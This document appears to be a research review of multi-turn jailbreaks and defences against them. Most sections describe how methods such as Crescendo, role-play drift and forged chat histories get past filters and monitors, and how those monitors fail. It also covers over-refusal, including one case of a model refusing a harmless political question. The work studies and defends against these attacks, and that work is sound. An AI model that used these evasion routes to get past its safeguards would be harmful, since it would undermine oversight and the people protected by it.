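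Reacting to replies can also pull an attacker away from its goal. He and colleagues found that refusals and safety warnings could divert their attacker, making its later messages more harmless in failed attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues describe a similar drift. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, the attacking model needed instructions not to soften its goal, because it would otherwise turn a request to argue for a position into a request to argue against it. A plan written in advance avoids this problem but can't make use of a helpful reply.

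The MT-JailBench results seem to show that reacting to the target's replies helps an attack succeed. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two online attacks, were the strongest under strict conditions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their ability to react may be why. But the other three attacks also rewrite their prepared messages when the target refuses, and the five differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would have one attacking model write five messages either all in advance or one at a time after seeing each reply, with the same instructions and scoring.

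### What would a fair comparison look like?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether multi-turn conversations make the bookshop chatbot more likely to give away the endings of novels. For each novel, the tester could compare three ways of using five queries: sending the same message in five new conversations, sending five messages that each improve on the last, each in a new conversation, or sending five messages in one conversation. The same person or model should write the messages in every condition.

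Every message that reaches the chatbot has to count as a query, including those the tester later deletes from the history. "One attempt" can mean a single message or a whole conversation. Song and colleagues compare single messages with conversations of up to six messages, allowing one attempt for each. He and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 96.7% of requests against GPT-4o within five attempts, but each attempt could have up to five turns, so any of up to 25 replies could count as a success.

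Each condition should also use the same number of judge calls, both for scoring and for any feedback to the attacker. If the judge scores all five replies in one condition, it should score all five in the others. Scoring the last reply separately would show whether the chatbot gave the harmful answer only at the end of the conversation or had already given it earlier. The final score should come from a judge that gave the attacker no feedback, because an attacker can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. A person should check a sample of verdicts from each condition, since Chouldechova and colleagues warn that error rates can differ between attacks.

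*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, adds that researchers should report the maximum number of turns, whether they reset the conversation between trials, and whether success requires one harmful reply or a completed task.

The tester should then report the share of endings obtained after each of the five queries. Sending the first message perhaps 20 times for each novel would give a separate estimate of p, which the tester could use to calculate how often fresh tries alone should succeed. If the five-message conversations do better than that, and better than the improved messages sent in new conversations, the conversation history probably helped.

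Finally, the results need confidence intervals. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that small evaluations have wide intervals and make comparisons unreliable. The revised AutoAdv used 100 requests per test, so its 95% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98%. Removing the part of the attack that learns from earlier successes lowered the rate to 89%, a drop that could be due to chance. Repeated runs on one novel don't count as independent novels, so the tester should calculate intervals by resampling whole novels, with all their runs, rather than individual replies.

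## What changes inside the model as the conversation grows?

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). These numbers depend on the text before the token, so the same sentence is represented differently inside the model after different conversations.

Researchers look for information in these numbers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the text from its representation, such as whether the text is harmful. A linear probe does this with a single direction. For example, researchers can average the representations of many harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones, and score a new prompt by how far its representation lies along the resulting direction. If a probe works, the representations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does,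 researchers change the numbers while the model runs, which they call steering, and check whether its answers change.

### One reply after more and more history

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft studied five Crescendo conversations that had ended in harmful replies. They kept each reply word for word and varied how much of the conversation came before it, from the last user message alone to the whole dialogue. This resembles the way conversations are shortened to measure the effective horizon, but here the model generates no new text, so the test measures how the model represents an existing reply, not whether it would write that reply.

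The researchers used Llama 3 8B and RR, the version with circuit breakers that Scale's red-teamers also attacked. For each model, they trained a probe on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. Each probe was a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The probes classified 99.7% and 99.9% of test tokens correctly. Accuracy on new replies may be lower, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply probably appeared in both the training and test sets.

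The probes classified the same harmful reply as less harmful when more of the conversation came before it. Adding just one earlier exchange usually caused a sharp drop in the share of the reply's tokens that they classified as harmful. The exception was a conversation about firearms. When the whole conversation was included, the replies were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones. The paper plots these shares without listing them, so the size of the shift is hard to state exactly.

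The result may explain why circuit breakers do badly against Crescendo. Circuit breakers are a form of extra training on harmful exchanges, with the penalty

max(0, cos(a, b))

where a is the original model's representation of a harmful exchange and b is the retrained model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training pushes harmful text away from its old representation and disrupts the output. A second penalty keeps harmless text where it was. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the method had cut the success of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the original model.

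The harmful examples in the circuit-breaker training were single exchanges. If a Crescendo reply has a representation similar to harmless text, the training doesn't teach the model to disrupt it. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by moving the representation back and checking whether the circuit breakers then worked.

### Is it the turns or the text?

Conversation history always changes the representation of a reply, because each token's representation depends on the tokens before it. A shift in that representation therefore shows that the model represents the history. It does not show that dividing the content into turns caused the shift, because each extra exchange also adds information, length and an earlier reply.

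The control that would tell is to put the same text in one message. Bullwinkel and colleagues included this among four versions of the input, always followed by the same final reply:

| Before the final reply | Share of the reply's tokens classified as harmful |
|---|---|
| The whole Crescendo conversation | Low |
| The same text, including the model's replies, in one user message | Nearly identical |
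| The conversation with the earlier replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
| A direct harmful request | Much higher |

The text produced the shift even without separate turns or assistant labels. When the researchers let the circuit-breaker model answer the combined message, it produced the forbidden material in four of the five cases. For these conversations, the internal evidence favours accumulated content over conversation history as the explanation. It also suggests that labelling text as the model's own did not change how the model treated it.

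Masking the earlier replies leaves them in the input but prevents the final reply from drawing on them directly. In some conversations this made the final reply look more harmful, so the earlier replies had helped to make it look harmless. In the others, the researchers suspect that the user's messages were the main reason it looked harmless.

This evidence comes from only five conversations on two versions of one small model. Flattening weakened the attacks in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests, even though the replies stayed in the text, so similar representations on one model don't guarantee similar behaviour on others.

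The single-message control also doesn't rule out an effect of length. The probes were trained on single exchanges, so any long history might make a reply look less like the harmful examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness. To test for an effect of length, they could keep the reply and replace the history with unrelated exchanges of the same length. They could also put a harmless reply after a Crescendo conversation to see whether the history shifts every reply in the same direction.

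### Does the model lose sight of the harm?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo leads the model to treat a harmful request as harmless. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and computed a harmfulness direction from the final user messages of attacks and of harmless dialogues. This direction separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack.

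The two results can both be right. Husieva and Alvarez measured the model's activations at the end of the user's message, before the model replied, and derived their direction from whole conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations during the reply, with a probe trained on single exchanges. Such a probe could miss harm that the model still represents and that a probe trained on conversations would detect.

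However, the improvement over turns may occur simply because attackers' later messages are often more openly harmful, as He and colleagues found. Husieva and Alvarez offer this explanation themselves. Their direction may also detect attacks by their style, because the harmful goals appeared in attack conversations and the harmless goals in ordinary dialogues.

The single-message control gave a different result here. Putting the conversation in one message generally made harmful and harmless cases harder to separate, as did removing the history. This could mean that the division into turns matters, but the direction came from conversations in the normal format and may fit the combined format less well. Computing a new direction from combined messages would settle that.

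Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly related to a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. They used the second direction as a stand-in for refusal. If that stand-in is accurate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. The study is correlational, though, and the researchers did not steer the models to test this.

### When the meaning of a direction changes

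A probe can also mislead because the direction it relies on changes meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The direction reversed for questions about chakras, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones, but it stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

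The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. A probe for truth would therefore have failed on the subject of the conversation. If harmfulness behaves like this, a reply may look harmless after a long Crescendo conversation because the direction has changed.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports that agreement in models' internal representations lagged behind the agreement in their replies. The lag remained when the researchers computed the direction they used to measure internal agreement from first turns alone instead of from all turns.

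Lampinen and colleagues used a chakra script written by another model, so a fabricated history was enough to produce the changes. In a second conversation, about whether the model is conscious, Gemma's own replies produced changes similar to those from a script. These results fit the finding that forged replies can steer a conversation.

Subject matter explains only part of how the representations change. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the representations shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking, even though the history only grew. Stories written at the user's request, including one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much weaker effects than conversations in which the model itself claimed to be conscious. The researchers think the representations follow the role the model is playing. However, the stories and conversations also differed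 in wording, so a closer comparison would present the same words once as dialogue and once as a story.

### Signals that fade as text accumulates

The detector that Sheta and Masoudi tested on human jailbreaks uses gradients (the changes training would make to a model's parameters) rather than representations. Its signal weakened as they joined more neighbouring messages before scoring. Jailbreaks scored higher than real chats 81% of the time when messages were scored separately, 79% when two were joined, 76% with three and 74% with seven. In conversations with at least seven user messages, the figure was 86% for separate messages and 74% for the whole history.

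The researchers used reasonable controls, matching the real chats to the jailbreaks in length and keeping the scoring rule the same. They suspect that harmless messages dilute a signal that comes from one or two harmful ones, but that can't explain why joining all the messages slightly helped on Qwen2.5 7B. When they tried to remove the part of the signal that comes from ordinary conversation, detection got worse.

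The choice of harmless conversations mattered more than the amount of history. With three messages joined, the jailbreaks scored higher than artificial harmless chats 98% of the time, but higher than real ones only 76% of the time. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial chats wrongly flagged 91% of the real ones. Claims about how much safety information survives in a long conversation therefore depend heavily on which harmless chats are used for comparison.

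The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of turns, because the detector joins the user's messages into one text and leaves out the model's replies. It measures the effect of adding more of the user's text, which is a matter of content and length. Sheta and Masoudi could test dilution directly by adding harmless messages to a fixed attack.

### How stable is the refusal signal?

A short harmless exchange may hardly affect a model's internal tendency to refuse. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for Llama 3.1 8B by comparing harmful prompts the model refused with harmful prompts it answered. They averaged a prompt's alignment with this direction over all layers and counted the refusal signal as active if the average was above zero.

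The signal was active for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests sent alone. It was active for 89.5% when the requests came after a harmless question on a related topic and the model's answer, a net loss of seven requests. The rate fell from 94% to 88% on one benchmark and from 92% to 91% on the other.

This is a useful counterexample to the idea that any conversation weakens refusals, but it is a mild test because it adds only one exchange and states the harmful request plainly. Crescendo's last message, by contrast, often makes sense only with the history. The cutoff also hides any weakening that leaves the score above zero. Kwon and colleagues call the setting minimal.

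The change was much larger in the role-playing attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues. They report a steady drift away from representations related to refusal, with abrupt shifts brought on by the role. Every message in the attack repeats the role, so the amount of role-playing text grows with the number of turns. Putting all that text in one message would show whether the drift requires multiple turns.

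Steering gives some evidence that refusal directions affect behaviour. In *Furina* (2026), suppressing the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B made some attacks more successful, mainly those close to the point where the model would refuse. It had essentially no effect on one kind of reworded request. A drift away from refusal could contribute to a jailbreak, but other things must matter too.

### Persona drift

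The strongest causal evidence concerns the character a model adopts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average representation of the role-playing answers from that of the model's normal answers. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its usual character as a helpful assistant.

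The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. During coding and writing tasks, the target models stayed close to their usual character. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted away from it, even though nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Conversations of similar length had very different effects, so length alone can't explain the drift.

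A model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues could use the text of that message alone to predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model may therefore seem to drift because the user's messages become more emotional or philosophical, and a task-like message might bring it back. But users write those messages in response to the conversation, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history. Sending late messages alone in new conversations would show how much the history adds.

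Drift can make harmful answers more likely. In another test, the first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

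To test whether position on the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which stops a representation from moving too far from the assistant end. If h is the representation, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If the position is 3 and the limit is 5, the method adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is already above 5, it changes nothing.

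Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked models to play a harmful character, and it did not lower performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests, so the 60% figure may somewhat overstate the benefit. Still, changing the representation changed the models' behaviour, which a probe alone can't show.

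Those jailbreaks did not build up over a conversation. For longer dialogues, the evidence is case studies. In one, a simulated user in distress talked with Llama 3.3 70B, which drifted away from its usual character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this. This suggests that the drift contributed to the harmful answer, but it doesn't show whether the division into turns or the text itself caused the drift. Researchers could separate these causes by putting the same dialogue in one message, measuring the model's position on the axis, and testing both versions with and without capping.

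## What does each answer imply for defences?

A company can train a chat model to refuse, run a separate filter over its conversations, or limit how people use it. Which of these should help most depends on why multi-turn jailbreaks work:

| If success comes from | A matching defence | What that defence would miss |
|---|---|---|
| the content supplied | A filter that reads the combined text | Content outside that text |
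| the order of messages | A monitor that tracks how the conversation develops | Attacks that don't build up gradually |
| the model's own replies | A filter that reads the replies; a check for altered history | For the check, harmful replies the model really wrote |
| the attacker's adaptation | Replies that give the attacker less to work with | Attacks written in advance |
| extra tries | Limits across conversations and accounts | Attacks that work the first time |
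| the amount of context | Safety training on long contexts | Short attacks |

A turn-level monitor checks one message or exchange, while a conversation-level monitor checks the whole dialogue. Both can cause over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A monitor's success at catching attacks is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

### Does a filter do better with the whole conversation?

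Gibbs and colleagues tested two filters on their coded attacks. One was NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, and the other was a simpler filter of their own. Both ask a language model whether a message is harmful. The researchers ran each filter on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4, with and without access to the earlier messages. These are the shares of attacks that got through:

| Filter and input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
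|---|---|---|
| NeMo, each message alone | 45.5% | 0% |
| NeMo, with the history | 62.2% | 0% |
| Own filter, each message alone | 5.2% | 0% |
| Own filter, with the history | 17.5% | 0% |
| NeMo, attack in a single prompt | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Own filter, attack in a single prompt | 27.2% | 14.1% |

On GPT-3.5, both filters did worse when they were given the history. On GPT-4, they stopped every conversation but let through many of the single prompts, although the text was nearly the same. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the filters often respond to harmful-looking words rather than to a prompt's meaning.

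The scoring may also explain part of the difference. The filter checked every message in a conversation, and one flag was enough to count the attack as blocked. Extra turns therefore gave the filter more chances to catch an attack than a single prompt did, just as they give an attacker more chances to succeed. The same rule also produces more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% of harmless 20-message conversations.

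NeMo's perfect score on GPT-4 is much less impressive given that it also flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations in the same code. The researchers' own filter flagged only 2.1% of these, but it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations containing words associated with harm, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse. On GPT-3.5, the researchers' filter flagged 77.1% of conversations of this second kind.

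In the M2S experiments, which used ordinary language, Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 rated 66.1% of the original MHJ conversations as safe. It rated 56.6% of the folded versions with bullets as safe, and 58.5% of those with numbers or code. Combining the text therefore improved detection by about 8 to 10 percentage points, which fits the content explanation, but the filter still missed more than half of the attacks. For 71.0% of the conversations, at least one of the three folded versions got through, so an attacker who tried all three would succeed against the filter more often than one who used the original conversation.

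### Reading a compressed conversation

Since most of the human-written attacks still work when folded, a filter might be able to detect them in folded form, which is much shorter. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three open filters to do this. Each filter learned either from complete dialogues or from the user's messages alone, in one of the three M2S formats. The training set had 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, averaging 10.6 user messages each.

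Kim then measured recall, the share of attacks that a filter catches, on 2,037 multi-turn attacks from a benchmark called SafeDialBench:

| Filter | Complete dialogues | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

With the bulleted list, Qwen3Guard processed 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231, a reduction of 94.6%. Training on folded conversations took about 169,000 tokens, while training on complete dialogues took 15.7 million, 93 times as many.

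The training cost grows so quickly because of how Kim prepares the complete dialogues. A model first writes the missing replies and has to reread the growing conversation each time. The filter then trains on the first turn, the first two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. For n turns, with U tokens in an average user message and R in an average reply, that second stage takes

(U + R) × n(n + 1)/2

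tokens, while the folded version needs only about nU. With ten turns and U equal to R, the two stages together take 21 times as many tokens as the folded version. The measured ratio was higher because real replies were much longer than the messages. But not all of the saving comes from compression. Training on each complete dialogue once, without all the shorter versions, would also have been much cheaper.

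The accuracy results are less convincing. Kim emphasises Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall with the bulleted list, but recall fell in the other eight comparisons. Average recall was 51% across the nine folded versions and 76% for complete dialogues. Qwen3Guard's success also seems fragile. Replacing bullets with numbers lowered its recall by 60 points, and when Kim trained it on all three formats together, its recall on bulleted lists was only 31.4%. The bulleted runs also used different random seeds from all the others.

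SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so it can't show how often these filters flag harmless conversations, and a filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Kim measured false alarms in a smaller test of Llama Guard 3, with 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. In every format, the filter caught 98% of the attacks and flagged one or two of the harmless conversations. The same filter caught at most a quarter of the SafeDialBench attacks on average, so its accuracy evidently depends heavily on the kind of attack.

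Compressed reading should fail when the user's messages can't be understood without the model's replies. If a filter reads only the user's side of the Ligurian dinner conversation, it can't determine what is in "the second one". In Crescendo attacks, too, each message builds on what the model has just written. The gradient detector that Sheta and Masoudi tested also ignores replies, and it did no better than chance on Crescendo conversations. Kim acknowledges that without the replies, a filter may miss the point at which a model begins to comply. One-sentence summaries of the replies might be a reasonable compromise, since Huang and colleagues found that they often preserved enough information for ordinary tasks.

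A filter that reads one conversation at a time should also fail when the parts of a request are in different sessions. Suppose someone asks a bookshop chatbot about a different suspect in each conversation and then works out the murderer by elimination. No conversation contains the ending, so the filter can't find it even by reading every word. Sheta and Masoudi point out another gap. Harmful instructions may be in a document that the model retrieves rather than in any user message.

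### Tracking how the messages relate

A monitor that scores each message separately has to combine the scores. Averaging can hide a single dangerous message. If one message out of 20 has a risk score of 0.9 and the others have 0.05, the average is 0.09. Using the highest score avoids this problem but misses an aim that no message reveals by itself. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis which concludes that averaging the risk of each turn is insufficient by construction.

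In June 2026, Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler described a detector that compares the turns of a conversation with one another (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*). One network converts each user message or model reply into a numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries, using their order and whether the user or the model wrote each one. It also has access to the individual words.

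Processing the messages separately takes less computation than processing the conversation as one long text, because the number of token comparisons grows with the square of the length. With 24 messages of 256 tokens each, one long text has 6,144 tokens and requires about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing the messages separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, plus the relatively small amount of computation needed to relate them to one another.

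Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. These are some of their results:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same design, but averaging the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |

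The detector's recall was 16.5 points higher, and its false alarms fewer, when it related the messages to each other instead of averaging them. This is good evidence that a monitor benefits from more than a list of separate scores. It is weaker evidence about the effect of message order, because averaging also removed the detector's ability to look back at particular words. When the researchers removed only that ability, recall fell only to 90.8%, although false alarms rose to 5.1%. Shuffling the messages would show how much the detector depends on their order.

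The two Llama results suggest that giving a monitor more history isn't enough. The same model caught about as many attacks when given the last four turns as when given the whole conversation. The instructions differed between the two tests, but the result resembles what Gibbs and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. A monitor also has to be able to use the history, and Hu and colleagues' detector was trained on nearly 100,000 examples.

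The comparison with Claude probably gives the new detector an advantage, because only the detector was trained on the paper's training set. According to the paper, the researchers generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks (55%), and several of those attack types also appear in the training set. They removed conversations that overlapped with the training data, but the remaining ones can still share its style.

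Even a false-alarm rate of 2.8% could be a serious problem in practice, because attacks are much rarer than in the test set, where they make up 42% of the conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak. Out of 100,000 conversations, the detector would flag about 92 of the 100 jailbreaks, but also about 2,800 harmless conversations, or roughly 30 for every real attack. If a flag blocks the user, most blocked users will have done nothing wrong. A flag that only sends the conversation to a slower, more accurate check would do less damage.

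TurnGate, another defence, decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue. It considers both the history and the reply that the model is about to give, and it aims to block the first reply that would make the harm possible. In training, it receives a reward r for each decision, but the training signal for a decision at turn i also includes the rewards from all later turns. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* limits this to the next K turns:

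A_i = r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_(i+K)

The sum stops early if the conversation ends. With K = 0, each decision depends only on its own reward. The researchers tested values of K from 0 to 6 as well as the original rule. At TurnGate's usual blocking threshold, longer windows generally gave better results. But when they chose the best threshold for each version on separate data, the differences nearly disappeared. The standard deviation of the main accuracy score across all the windows was 0.16%.

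This means that training doesn't need to pass rewards back over many turns. It doesn't mean that TurnGate can do without the conversation history, since every version still read the whole dialogue. Testing whether the history matters would require shortening the text that TurnGate reads. The experiment also shows how a fixed threshold can make one monitor look better than another when they mainly differ in how readily they block.

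Other defences use the conversation in different ways:

- *THRD* (2026) describes a system that judges the user's cumulative intent and also checks whether the model's replies could help with later harm. The reply check runs after the user has received the reply and affects only the next turn, so it can't stop a reply that is already harmful.
- *Cognitive Firewall* runs three checks before the model answers and another on the answer. Any one of them can block. One treats what users claim about their role as unproven.
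- *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a moderator on dialogues that people have labelled. The moderator warns the target model about hidden intent, and the reported reduction in ASR is 51.2%.
- *TRACE* (2026), published in August, trains a model to look for clues across the dialogue before it chooses how to respond. An October defence with the same name works quite differently.

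Fewer defences aim at the attacker's adaptation. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* describes one, D-Judge, as modifying the target's replies to interrupt an attack's progress. This should do little against an attacker such as SEMA, which writes all its messages before the target replies.

### Checking that the history is genuine

Fabricated histories should be the easiest part of the problem to fix, because a company can keep its own record of what its model said. But many website chatbots rely on the user's browser to supply the conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), which Giovanny and colleagues cite, found that about 8,000 websites used one of the eight plugins that didn't check the history. Seven of the eight let an attacker forge system messages as well as assistant messages. Forged system messages don't appear in the website owner's log, so the owner may never find out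 about them.

A server can avoid this by storing the history itself and ignoring the browser's copy. If the history has to be stored elsewhere, the server can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and compare it with a freshly computed one before each reply. Changing even one word produces a different fingerprint. In tests of such a check, Giovanny and colleagues detected all 126 alterations to stored history on each model they tried, with no false alarms. They cite earlier work in which such checks added only about 2% to 4% to the total running time.

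The check shows whether somebody has changed the history, but not whether the history is safe. In a live Crescendo attack, the model wrote the earlier replies itself, so the fingerprints match. The check also doesn't stop an attacker from pasting an invented dialogue into a user message. If the assistant label makes little difference, as the internal measurements by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues suggest for five conversations, authenticating history removes only a small part of the danger. If models give more weight to text labelled as their own replies than to the same text from a user, the check is more useful.

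Giovanny and colleagues also tested false premises split across several harmless-looking pieces. Checks that examined one piece at a time missed them. They therefore recommend tracking the whole conversation to catch this kind of attack and using fingerprints to detect altered records. Standard defences that look for suspicious wording were a poor alternative because they flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

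Model providers can't simply ban assistant messages that the model didn't write, because developers have legitimate uses for them. Anthropic's check on altered messages is also easy for a developer to avoid. The company that runs the chatbot is better placed to check the history, since it knows which messages its users should be able to write.

### Counting attempts across conversations

If extra tries explain much of an attack's success, even a weak monitor can help, provided that the company keeps track of its flags. Suppose each conversation has a 2% chance of producing a jailbreak. Fifty independent conversations would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Now suppose a monitor flags 20% of the failed attempts, and the company suspends the account at the first flag. In each conversation, the chance of success is 2% and the chance of suspension is 0.98 × 20%, or 19.6%. The chance that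 the attacker succeeds before being suspended is therefore at most

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.196) ≈ 9%

even with unlimited tries. The monitor misses four out of five failed attempts, but it still cuts the attacker's chances from 64% to 9%. This depends on the company being able to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. It also gives no protection against an attack that works on the first try.

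This also hurts harmless users. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, someone who has 100 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Suspending people after a single flag would eventually affect most heavy users. A company could wait for several flags before suspending someone, or respond to the first with stricter filtering.

### Training the model to refuse

In *TRACE* (short for "trajectory return attribution and contrastive erasure"), Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the target model itself instead of adding a monitor. They used 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. Every example was a single exchange, so the training included no multi-turn attacks.

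The method treats some words of an answer as more important than others. For each token in a safe answer, the researchers compare how likely it is under the original model and under a copy with its refusal direction removed. If r_j is the difference in log-probability for token j, the token's score is

G_j = r_j + λG_(j+1)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Each token therefore gets part of the credit for what follows it. Suppose r is 0.2 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", and nothing follows. With λ = 0.5, "I" scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2. The training then gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, which encourages the model to begin an answer in a way that leads to a refusal.

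For harmful answers, the method picks the positions where the model's probability for the harmful text has risen most from the original model's. It then discourages the recorded token and some likely alternatives. A penalty on large training steps is meant to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

Li, Li and colleagues tested five models against seven multi-turn attacks, and TRACE had the lowest ASR of the training methods in all 35 combinations. However, the scores listed for the original Qwen3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B on all seven attacks, which looks like a copying error. The Llama results are the most useful, because Llama is also the only model on which the researchers measured over-refusal. For that they used the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A setting called the penalty radius controls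 the balance between the two:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average multi-turn ASR | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 5.48% |
| W-DOOR, an earlier training method | 59.3% | 11.75% |
| TRACE, radius 0.01 | 31.3% | 12.15% |
| TRACE, radius 0.05 (default) | 27.1% | 17.23% |
| TRACE, radius 0.1 | 25.6% | 22.93% |
| TRACE, radius 0.2 | 23.6% | 47.52% |

The mildest version of TRACE provides most of the benefit. It cuts the average ASR by almost half and raises refusals of safe prompts by 6.7 points. Going from there to the strongest version lowers ASR by another 7.7 points but raises those refusals by 35.4 points. W-DOOR caused nearly as many unnecessary refusals as the mildest version of TRACE but hardly reduced ASR, so TRACE isn't just making the model refuse more of everything.

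The content explanation suggests why there is a trade-off. If an attack such as ActorAttack works because it consists of innocent-looking questions, a model that learns to refuse those questions will also refuse some people who ask them innocently. A model can avoid this only if something else, such as the rest of the conversation, distinguishes attackers from innocent users. TRACE's training examples contain no earlier conversation from which to learn that distinction.

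One of the paper's examples shows the drawback. After a general conversation about criticisms of political leaders, the user asked which criticisms people most often make of the current president. The model refused and described such criticism as illegal or harmful. The judge recorded a failed attack, so the unnecessary refusal counted as a success for the defence. In another case, the judge counted an attack as successful although the model had refused to help with a threat.

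If training on short, single exchanges can halve the success rate of multi-turn attacks, single exchanges must contain much of what makes those attacks work. This fits the content explanation better than explanations based on length or on the model's record of cooperation. But more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded at the default setting, and those may depend more on the conversation.

If context length explains why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed, safety training on long contexts would be the natural defence. Since unrelated padding had little effect on most chat models, such training probably wouldn't help much against attacks of a few thousand tokens. It may be more useful for safety filters, whose detection rates fell sharply when harmless text diluted the harmful part.

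XSTest, the over-refusal test, uses separate prompts, so it can't show whether TRACE makes a model refuse in the middle of a long harmless conversation. The researchers' two tests of general ability can't show this either, because they use multiple-choice questions and the model doesn't write any text. A better test would count how many long conversations about sensitive subjects end in a refusal when the user has no harmful aim.

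### What laboratories do now

Large developers combine several of these defences. OpenAI says it combines trained refusals, safety classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activations for signs of cyberattacks. For GPT-6 Astra, whose system card appeared in September 2026, it also improved how the safeguards handle context from more than one conversation, the kind of defence needed when somebody splits a request across sessions or keeps starting again. OpenAI also treats accounts more strictly if it considers them higher risk.

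Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in a separate safety overview that Astra is also more resistant over longer interactions. When the company uses Astra and similar models internally, it monitors entire interactions, including the models' reasoning.

Anthropic tests single-turn requests, multi-turn conversations and over-refusal separately. In its evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests and rarely refused harmless requests. A combined score could have hidden the decline on single requests. The system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports the three kinds of test separately.

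When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made its filters cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. It also said that it planned to reduce these false alarms after the launch.

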